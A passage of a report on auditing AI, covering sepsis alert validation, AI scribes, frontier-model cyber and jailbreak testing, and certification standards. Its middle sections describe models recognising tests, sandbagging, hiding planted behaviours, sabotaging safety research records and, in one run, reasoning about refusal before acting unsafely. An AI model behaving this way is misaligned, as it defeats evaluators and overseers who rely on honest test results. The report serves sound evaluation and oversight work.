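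| Accuracy | Share of all patients it classifies correctly | 890 of 1,000 (89%) | 898 of 1,000 (90%) |

The software is the same, but nurses at one hospital find sepsis behind almost every second page and nurses at the other behind one page in seven. The general formula, where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

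Accuracy is the least useful measure in the table. At the hospital where 2 per cent of patients have sepsis, an alert that never fired would be correct for about 98 per cent of patients, making it more accurate than this one.

Whether the alert is worth having depends on how bad a false page is compared with a missed case, which none of these measures takes into account. Van Calster and colleagues recommend net benefit, which weights false alerts by their relative harm and subtracts them from true ones. If a hospital would accept up to nine false pages to catch one case, each false page counts as a ninth of a true one. At 2 per cent sepsis, the net benefit per 1,000 patients is then 16 − 98/9, or about 5, so the alert is better than no alert. If the nurses are so stretched that the hospital would accept only four false pages, the net benefit is 16 − 98/4, or −8.5, and the hospital should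 leave the alert off. The hospital has to supply the weighting, since neither the vendor nor the auditor knows how busy its nurses are.

### How many patients a test needs

Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, suggest aiming for a 95 per cent confidence interval no wider than 10 percentage points, or about 5 either side of the estimate. To estimate a sensitivity of s this precisely, an auditor needs s(1 − s) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 1.96)² sepsis cases, which is 246 if s is 0.8. Finding that many cases takes about 2,460 patients if 10 per cent have sepsis, and 12,300 if 2 per cent do.

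A hospital that admits 3,000 patients a year, 2 per cent of them with sepsis, would need just over four years to collect 246 cases. By then the vendor might well have replaced the software. After one year and 60 cases, a measured sensitivity of 80 per cent would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, which is too wide to tell a good alert from a mediocre one.

The false alarm rate is much easier to measure because nearly every patient contributes to it. About 3,500 patients, or 14 months of admissions, would be enough to estimate specificity to within one percentage point. A small hospital can therefore find out on its own how much work the alert will create. To learn how many cases the alert misses, the hospital has to pool its records with those of similar hospitals or rely partly on someone else's test.

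Published tests are often too small as well. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 tests of a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate. They used 100 patients in each test and assumed that the model was perfectly calibrated. Where the model predicted a risk below 5 per cent, the apparent rate of deterioration ranged from zero to about 30 per cent by chance alone. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the condition and 100 without. Riley and colleagues accept that as a starting point but prefer to calculate the sample size for each model and setting.

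### Comparing groups of patients

An alert can work well on average but badly for one group of patients, and checking for this requires a much larger sample. If one patient in ten belongs to the group, and 2 per cent of the group have sepsis, the auditor needs 123,000 patients to get 246 cases from that group. Even then, a comparison between two groups with 246 cases each has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, so a real gap of 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

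Mass General Brigham's test was very large, but under Sepsis-3 it included only 495 Black patients with sepsis, 209 Asian patients and 36 patients grouped as multiracial or other. At a sensitivity of 80 per cent, the margins of error would be about 3.5, 5 and 13 percentage points. The two critical access hospitals in the test, a US category of small and mostly rural hospitals, contributed 102 cases under Sepsis-3 but only 19 under the quality-reporting definition, which is too few to estimate sensitivity precisely.

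Neither of the 2026 studies found a racial group for whom the model clearly failed. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients. Wong and colleagues found that performance followed a group's underlying rate of sepsis, with no sign of a separate effect of age, sex, race or ethnicity. These results are only partly reassuring because both studies used definitions of sepsis that depend on what clinicians did. If clinicians overlook sepsis more often in one group, the missed cases are not counted in the test and the alert looks equally good for everyone.

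### The Epic model from 2021 to 2026

In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis model. They used records from 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. Fierce Healthcare reported that the AUROC was 0.63, against 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents and other data the company had presented. At the hospital's threshold the model missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases, although it flagged 18 per cent of all patients. Only 12 per cent of those it flagged had sepsis. Clinicians were already treating many of the sepsis patients it flagged, and it identified only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics.

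Most of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. So an auditor who only recalculated Epic's figures from Epic's data might have confirmed them.

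Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning hospitals should do before using the model, and that their threshold was low and suited to a rapid response team screening broadly. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more than the 67 per cent of cases it already missed, and changing the threshold does not affect the AUROC. The researchers' threshold was also within the range Epic recommended, according to Kamran and colleagues. Epic had a stronger case in denying that the model was secret, since its customers could see the full formula, though people outside those hospitals could not.

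Some hospitals turned the alerts off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. Epic released a new model in 2022 and adopted the Sepsis-3 definition. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that it began work on the model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared.

Andrew Wong also led the 2026 study of the new version, which covered 227,091 hospital visits. The model's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, better than the old version's at every site and this time roughly in line with Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86. But the model can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count yet. At Michigan this removed 30 per cent of sepsis cases. Counting those cases as missed would lower the study's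 benchmark sensitivity there from 60 per cent to about 42 per cent.

The new model had also been paging staff during the study. Pages may have led staff to order more cultures and antibiotics, and because those orders are part of the definition of a sepsis case, the study could have overstated the model's accuracy. Mass General Brigham avoided this problem by hiding the scores from clinicians, and the AUROC of 0.89 it found suggests that the improvement is real. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version.

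### After installation

A model's performance can change after installation even if nobody changes the software, a problem known as drift. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) suggests that the new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, but adds that even accurate alerts can disrupt an overstretched hospital.

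A working alert also changes the data that an auditor would use to check it. It prompts extra cultures and antibiotics, and it can lead to early treatment that prevents the organ damage the definition requires. A correct alert then looks like a false one. Wong and colleagues say that this problem has no standard solution.

Large hospital systems can monitor often. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC every week and found no drift over nearly six months. They had about 243 sepsis cases a week, compared with about one at the small hospital. The small hospital would do better to track how many pages the alert sends per 100 patients and how often an input such as a blood result is missing. Either figure can reveal a fault within days, without anyone having to decide who had sepsis.

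### AI note-takers

An AI note-taker, or scribe, listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Two good notes on the same visit can differ in almost every sentence, so an auditor can't score them as right or wrong, as they could an alert. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which physicians rated a sample of their own draft notes for wrongly included information, omissions, hallucinations (invented statements) and biased language.

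That is a good list of faults, but the physicians were a weak source of correct answers. A doctor who reads a fluent draft after a busy clinic may not notice that a symptom is missing, and omissions are the most common error these tools make. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) found omissions in all six products it compared. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), which also relied on clinicians checking their own notes, says that independent validation is difficult because the models are proprietary. This seems too pessimistic, since an auditor can compare a note with a recording of the visit without knowing anything about the model.

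Average quality scores are a poor guide to safety. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026), assessors scored 18 pairs of notes, with one by a clinician and one by an AI scribe in each pair. The AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate, and accuracy matters most when an error, such as the wrong drug, could harm the patient. Eighteen notes are also far too few to detect rare errors. Even if none of the 18 contained a dangerous mistake, the true rate could be as high as 15 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent would take about 300 notes with no such mistakes.

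A stronger test would start from recordings of real or acted consultations. Before seeing any draft, two clinicians would separately list the facts the note must contain. Other assessors, who didn't know which notes came from the AI, would then mark each omission and invention and judge whether it could change the patient's treatment. The auditor should run each recording through the scribe several times, because the output can vary, and should include recordings with strong accents, interpreters and several people talking at once.

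### What each kind of test can show

A retrospective test runs the software on stored records. It is cheap and can cover enough patients to compare groups, so it is the right place to start. But stored records may contain later corrections, or results that would have reached the live system too late to be used. The test also can't show the effects of acting on the software's output, because nobody acted on it.

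A silent trial like Mass General Brigham's, in which the software pages nobody, tests the hospital's real data feeds and shows how many pages staff would receive. It is the best way for a hospital to predict how the alert will perform on its own wards, but it can't show whether nurses will respond or patients will benefit.

Comparing results before and after a system is installed can overstate its benefit. Dutta and colleagues discuss a study in which the odds of death among sepsis patients fell by 44 per cent after a hospital introduced alerts from Epic's model. But staff who watch more closely for sepsis also diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate among patients diagnosed with sepsis even if no lives are saved.

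Randomised trials deal with this problem because chance decides who gets the software. Their results can also contradict those of a retrospective test. A few months after the poor result from Michigan, Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, reported on a randomised study at MetroHealth in Cleveland in which Epic's first model led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes in the emergency department. Both findings could be right, since the hospitals, patients and people who received the alerts all differed.

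The strongest recent example comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard reading or reading with AI. The software sorted the scans for reading by one or two radiologists and helped them find cancers.

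The trial's main outcome was interval cancer, which is cancer diagnosed between screenings. HealthDay (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That is roughly 82 women against 93, a difference that could be due to chance, but ecancer reported that AI "reduces" these diagnoses by 12 per cent. The trial was designed to show that AI was not meaningfully worse than two radiologists, and it did. Screening with AI also caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

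A retrospective test could not have shown this. It would have missed how radiologists behave when the software has already rated a scan low-risk, and stored records can't show what would have happened to a woman if her scan had been read through a different process. But the trial was slow. Women were enrolled from April 2021 to December 2022 and these results were published in January 2026, by which time a vendor could have updated its software several times. The trial also compared AI with two radiologists, so a country that uses only one would need a different comparison.

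An alert that hundreds of hospitals use justifies at least one randomised trial. Requiring one from every hospital or for every software update would be wasteful, and a silent trial of a few months is a reasonable minimum in those cases.

### Whether a result holds at another hospital

One laboratory's test can spare other hospitals work only if its results hold for them, and evidence from Epic's sepsis model suggests that much of what a test found would not. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases with the new version, one of the four health systems would need a threshold of 14 and another a threshold of 37. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an earlier study of nine hospitals, in which the first version did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

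A hospital can correct for this by putting its own sepsis rate into the formula for positive predictive value, but only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same from place to place. At 60 per cent sensitivity, specificity was 96 per cent at MetroHealth and 83 per cent at Michigan. Adjusting MetroHealth's figures for Michigan's sepsis rate of 4.1 per cent would have predicted that 39 per cent of flagged patients at Michigan had sepsis, but only 13 per cent did.

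Local training makes central testing even harder. All four health systems had adapted the new model to their own patients, so Wong and colleagues say they can't comment on how it performs without local training. A laboratory that tested the vendor's standard version would not be testing the model that any of these hospitals uses.

Some laboratory findings should still apply across hospitals. A laboratory could discover that the alert relies on antibiotic orders, that it gives no usable score in the first hour, or that it fails badly for a group of patients too small for any one hospital to study. It could also test the alert on records from several kinds of hospital and publish the full range of results instead of an average. Each hospital would then need to run the alert silently on its own patients to set the threshold, count false alarms and confirm that blood results arrive in time.

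## Testing for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards

To check a frontier developer's claim about biological risk, evaluators give the model safer tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. They can't wait for an attack to test the claim, the way a hospital can check a sepsis alert by waiting to see which patients fall ill. How much the results prove depends on how well the tasks match the danger, how hard the evaluators pushed the model, and whether the model behaved as it would in real use.

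### From a threat to a test

The evaluator first defines the threat by specifying who the attacker is, what they want to do, and how much help from a model would be too much. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A test of ability measures only whether the model could contribute to the harm, not how likely or severe that harm is. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. This threshold is far more precise than "no serious risk", though people could still disagree about what counts as "hardened".

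The next step is to build tasks. Short puzzles test one skill at a time, but a real cyberattack chains dozens of steps together, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person about 20 hours. A biology test might use a harmless laboratory procedure that requires similar skills to a dangerous one. The test's validity then depends on an expert's judgement of how similar the two are.

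The evaluator then tries to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. If a model fails because the evaluator gave it poor tools or stopped it early, a more patient attacker may succeed with it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI allowed each model 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, in its February 2026 estimates of cyber ability. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a harder range in November, the median run used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. Under the February limit, AISI would almost certainly have recorded a failure.

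A score means little without a comparison. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* sorts cyber tasks into four levels, from those a technical non-expert could do to those that need an expert. No model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025, and a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them. For the biological claim, the best comparison is between people with the model and similar people with only a search engine and textbooks.

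### Testing refusals and filters

Evaluators test a model's dangerous abilities separately from its safeguards, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it. They test with the safeguards off to see what someone could do after stealing the model or getting around the safeguards, and with them on to see how hard they are to get around.

OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests use prompts designed to trick a model into helping with forbidden tasks. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of these requests, a large improvement on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 59 per cent. But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

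Real attempts to get around a model's safeguards aren't independent of one another. Repeating a refused request may achieve nothing, while a trick that works once may work on hundreds of other requests. The average refusal rate therefore matters less than whether a skilled team can find one trick that works widely, and how long that takes. Outside testers also need to know what kind of account they are using. OpenAI applies stricter refusals and broader monitoring to accounts it considers higher risk. A tester with an ordinary account may therefore face weaker protections than a suspected attacker would, and a tester with a flagged account may face stronger ones than most customers do.

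### Why "not found" differs from "absent"

Suppose an evaluator makes 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help from the developer's model, and the safeguards stop every one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. The evaluator can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, but can't say that it is zero. When there are no failures, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

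At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 failures a day. To rule out more than one failure a day with the same confidence, the evaluator would need about three million failure-free trials.

Even the 1 per cent limit holds only if the trials resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to one independent trial than to 300. Attackers also keep changing their requests until something works, rather than choosing them at random. The calculation therefore suits accidental failures, such as an occasional wrong drug dose, much better than deliberate attacks.

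Tests of ability have the same problem. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30 per cent, an evaluator who made only three attempts would have a 34 per cent chance of seeing no successes. Trials with people are often too small as well. Suppose 12 of 40 novices complete the laboratory task with the model and 10 of 40 complete it without. The measured benefit is 5 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 20 points either way, so the model could be helping a great deal.

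The wording of the conclusion should reflect this doubt. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level. For a severe threat, asking whether the danger can be ruled out is a better standard than asking whether anyone has proved it, because it doesn't reward a developer for weak testing.

### The Zero Energy cyber range

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The models started on a machine connected to the network but had no login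 to the company's systems, and they had to gain administrator control of the research systems.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

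The conditions matter as much as the scores. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- Software protected individual machines automatically, but no security team or AI system responded to the attack.
- AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
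- A setup error in the network's router let the models pose as machines inside the network. They could therefore reach protected services without first breaking into the computers that faced outwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and the goal was narrow.

The results show that both models can devise an attack that nobody planned for them, against good technical defences and without human help. They are reliable under these conditions, since a model that succeeds in all 12 runs probably has a true success rate of at least 78 per cent. The setup error doesn't account for the results, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range.

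These tests do not establish that the models could have broken in from outside or beaten a security team that was watching. They also do not show what a member of the public could do with the released versions, which have their safeguards on. A typical company might be harder to attack because it has defenders, or easier because it has old software and careless users.

AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical. That seems right, since the models were given only a goal and found their own strategy against a hardened target. However, the setup error makes it harder to call the attack complete from end to end. The test may understate the danger because AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and it says better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve the results.

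### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell a test from real use, although evaluators assume that they behave the same way in both. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. According to Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Li and colleagues cite, the rate at which the model remarked that it was being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

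Asking a model whether it is being tested is imperfect because the question may itself raise suspicion and the model may not answer honestly. It may also recognise a test only when asked. Counting unprompted remarks about being tested is worse. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an AISI comparison of two Anthropic models. When AISI asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent of tests and the older Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting only 2.3 per cent of the time, against 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. An auditor who counted remarks would have wrongly concluded that Opus 4.5 was better at recognising tests.

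It is less clear whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. On hazardous tasks, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the runs where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 per cent of the others. Suspecting a test may have made the model more careful, or the most artificial tasks may also have been the easiest to handle safely. In one run, a model reasoned that the correct response in a simulated test might be to refuse, then carried out the unsafe instruction. A model might even behave worse when it recognises a test, because actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

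*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of test recognition was measured. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that when models can recognise tests and suppress misbehaviour, a lack of failures is no longer strong evidence of safety. It proposes checking a model's internal signals for information that separates tests from real use. That would help, but finding such information wouldn't prove that the model acts on it. A reasonable minimum for now is to publish a recognition score beside every safety result, as Li and colleagues recommend.

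### Models that underperform on purpose

A model that is "sandbagging" deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which could lead its developer to apply weaker safeguards than it needs. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect this. One team trained two models to underperform on certain tests and prepared three honest models. To confuse the auditors, it gave some of the five models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to identify the underperforming models.

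In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read the models' answers, vary the questions and examine internal signals, but they could not retrain the models. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one that was sandbagging and wrongly flagging all three that were not. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. They classified two correctly, still below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

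Retraining on a single correct answer to a question from the same test brought both sandbagging models up to their full performance. Some models that weren't sandbagging improved too, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging. But for an evaluator of biological risk, restoring full performance is more useful than detecting sandbagging, because the evaluator mainly needs to know what the model can do. The evaluator should therefore retrain the model first and measure afterwards. This requires much deeper access than most outside testers get, and at least one correct answer, which may not exist for tasks that no person can do.

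Taylor and colleagues warn that their models may have been easier to restore than one that learned to sandbag on its own. They also used only one base model, one team of auditors and tests with clear right answers. There is some evidence that sandbagging occurs outside experiments. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 OpenAI report of models that showed signs of covert underperformance.

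### Searching for planted flaws

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a real model can't know whether there was anything to find. Researchers get around this by planting a flaw and counting how often auditors discover it, as Taylor and colleagues did. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country in models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit Anthropic runs on its own models before release. Shenoy and colleagues planted flaws in the records of AI safety experiments instead of in a model.

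| Experiment | What the researchers planted | Auditors and access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Deliberate underperformance in 2 of 5 models | 3 or 4 people; answers and internal signals, then retraining | 1 of 5 models classified correctly, then 2 of 5 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Unconcealed sabotage in 3 of 5 models | A person working with an automated auditor | All 3 found, with no false accusations |
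| Sheshadri and colleagues | One of 14 hidden behaviours in each of 56 models | An automated auditor; chat alone, or chat and one extra tool | 35.5% success with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool |
| Shenoy and colleagues | 33 flaws across 12 of 22 research records | 25 people with AI assistance, 90 minutes per record; full records and the right to rerun experiments | Auditors fully identified a flaw in 17% of the chances they had |

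Concealment seems to explain much of the difference. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to hide what they were doing, while Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess. In *AuditBench*, the best tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. It gave little advantage on models that had learned from examples and were trained most strongly against confessing. The scoring was generous, because the automated auditor could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. But the auditor ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one would probably do better.

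The best tools in *AuditBench* generated many varied prompts, and those that read or altered the model's internal signals did less well. Auditors should still ask for the white-box access that the weaker tools require, because the automated auditor often failed to use good evidence when a tool supplied it, and because the most effective method in Taylor and colleagues' experiment was retraining, which also requires white-box access. However, having this access doesn't mean auditors will find the flaw.

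Auditors often rely on a developer's own safety experiments, which AI systems increasingly help to run. In their experiment on research records, Shenoy and colleagues had a human expert play a sabotaging AI. The auditors were not significantly better than chance at telling sabotaged records from honest ones (AUROC 0.59). At one threshold, they would have caught 51 per cent of the sabotaged records and wrongly flagged 31 per cent of the honest ones. If only one record in a hundred were sabotaged, fewer than one in fifty flagged records would be sabotaged. The saboteur had an unusual advantage, though, having already run each experiment honestly and seen the true result.

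A single human audit scored 21.9 per cent on average, with half credit for a partly identified flaw, and pooling all three to six audits of each record raised the score to 47.0 per cent. That is a good reason to use a second audit team, although nobody even partly identified 16 of the 33 flaws. The best AI models, which could not rerun experiments, did somewhat better than individual people, with Claude Fable 5.1 fully identifying 32 per cent of the flaws, but the difference could be due to chance because there were only ten experiments.

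### Short testing windows

Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days before its release, from 10 to 13 November. Evaluators can run many copies of a model at once, so four days can be enough to measure how often it succeeds at a task that takes 15 hours. But that is hardly enough time to notice a setup error, repair the range and start again, or to search for a flaw that the model conceals. Taylor and colleagues' auditors had the equivalent of four people working for a week in their first phase, not counting preparation, and still got four out of five models wrong.

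Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of outside tests. A developer may have good commercial reasons for giving evaluators four days, but the short window limits what they can find. Because the developer can also change the model or its filters soon after a test, Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Continued access after release would also help, because evaluators could finish slower work and check the version customers use.

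### Tests that stop telling models apart

The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. At that rate, a range that takes five months to build is more than one doubling behind when it opens, unless its designers aim well beyond the best current model.

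Once two models solve every run, the success rate can't show which is more capable. Time and cost still can, at least for a while, and on Zero Energy they clearly favoured GPT-6.2 Astra. Another approach is to include tasks of very different difficulty. The security company Irregular did this in its FrontierCyber test, which uses real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

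| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The test separates the two models well and leaves room for stronger models to score higher. But GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones. The difficulty labels may reflect how hard the tasks are for people more than how hard they are for models. If so, a model's failure on every elite task is weak evidence that it can't do other tasks that an expert would call equally hard.

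Scoring partial progress can give earlier warning of dangerous abilities. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, so AISI could also see from its failed attempts how close the model came to taking over the whole network.

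## Advisory assurance and formal certification

After testing, the auditor must report the result to the people who will rely on it. Companies often describe the outcome as "certification", but they may mean any of five things, some of which give a hospital or government very little protection.

### Five meanings of "certified"

| What it may mean | Who issues it | Criteria | Who supervises the issuer | Can the issuer withdraw it? | Legal effect |
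|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A private report | Any consultant, university group or evaluator | Whatever the contract specifies | Usually nobody | It confers no status to withdraw, though the writer can retract the findings | None of its own |
| A signed attestation, such as a SOC 2 report | A licensed accounting firm | Published criteria that the client's managers say they meet | Professional bodies and licensing authorities | The firm can retract its opinion, but the report covers a past date or period and gives no continuing status | Usually none for the client, though the firm risks discipline or a lawsuit |
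| A certificate, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | A published standard | An accreditation body, if the certifier has sought accreditation | Yes, and it can also suspend the certificate or narrow its scope | None, unless a law or contract demands the certificate |
| Accreditation of the certifier | Usually a national accreditation body | Standards for certifiers and laboratories | Governments and other accreditation bodies | Yes | Sometimes a condition for official work, but it approves no AI system |
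| A government licence | A regulator | Legislation and official rules | Courts and legislators | Yes, usually with a right of appeal | The holder can't lawfully operate without it |

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are private reports in this sense, even though METR publishes them. They gave Anthropic no status that METR could withdraw. An attestation is also only an opinion, given with limited or reasonable assurance, but an accountant who signs one carelessly can lose the right to practise. A certificate is a claim that its holder currently meets a standard. If the holder stops meeting it, the certifier should suspend the certificate, and a customer can ask whether it is still valid.

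Accreditation causes the most confusion. It applies to the certifier, and only for particular standards, so a vendor does not become accredited by hiring an accredited auditor. Under SB 813, the California bill on AI auditing, the state would similarly designate auditors but would not approve AI systems. In US health care, however, accreditation also means approval of a hospital or company.

Some certificates work much like licences. Certain products cannot legally be sold in the EU without a certificate from a notified body, and most of these bodies are private companies. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator, they are called "notified" because a national authority verifies and designates them, then notifies the European Commission and the other member states.

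### The standards behind a certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. It requires the organisation to set policies and objectives, assign responsibilities, assess its risks, and check whether its own processes work. Certification bodies audit organisations against this standard, and ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), sets out what those bodies must do. The introduction to 42006 lists data quality, security, ethics and the validation of algorithms among the matters an AI management system covers.

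A 42001 certificate is not direct evidence that any model is accurate. The sepsis vendor could aim to flag 50 of every 100 sepsis patients, measure the rate each quarter, and investigate every shortfall. An auditor could find these processes in order and certify the vendor, even though its alert misses half the patients. The certificate is still useful, since a vendor with no process for measuring accuracy is unlikely to notice when it falls. But a hospital would be wrong to treat the certificate as proof of the vendor's 80 per cent figure.

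ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. A certificate normally lasts three years, with an audit at least once a year, and the people who did the audit must not decide whether to grant the certificate. A certifier may not sell advice on management systems, which removes much of the self-review threat. The rules also forbid certified companies from putting the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging, because buyers would assume that someone had tested the product.

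ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI to these general rules, including what auditors must know about the technology. A mandatory annex covers how long an audit must take. Gujarat's underpaid auditors seem to have saved money by skipping measurements, and a minimum number of audit days makes it harder to compete that way, though it doesn't ensure that auditors use the time well.

Two other standards are more relevant to whether a product works. ISO/IEC 17025 is for testing laboratories, which have to show that their methods are valid and account for the uncertainty in their results. ISO/IEC 17065 is for bodies that certify products, processes or services. A full chain for the sepsis alert might run like this:

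1. A certifier that meets 17021-1 and 42006 audits the vendor's management of AI and issues a 42001 certificate.
2. A laboratory accredited under 17025 for this kind of test runs one version of the alert on records from several hospitals and reports the share of sepsis cases flagged, with margins of error.
3. A product certifier that meets 17065 compares the laboratory's results with published criteria for sepsis alerts and decides whether that version passes. According to ISO/IEC, it can use the 42001 certificate to avoid repeating work.

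The third step is the weak point because somebody must first publish criteria for sepsis alerts, and hospitals differ so much that a single national threshold might be useless. Each buyer would still need its own silent trial. Product certification for AI is at an early stage. *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, from the industry association TÜV-Verband, announced the first joint AI certification programme by Germany's TÜV testing companies, which had just finished piloting it.

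### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

In the EU, a "conformity assessment" checks that a product meets legal requirements before it is sold. Under the AI Act, it applies to systems classed as high-risk, either because of what people use them for or because they are part of a regulated product. The rules for who does the check depend on the type of system, as the European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, changed some of these rules and postponed the dates.

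| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
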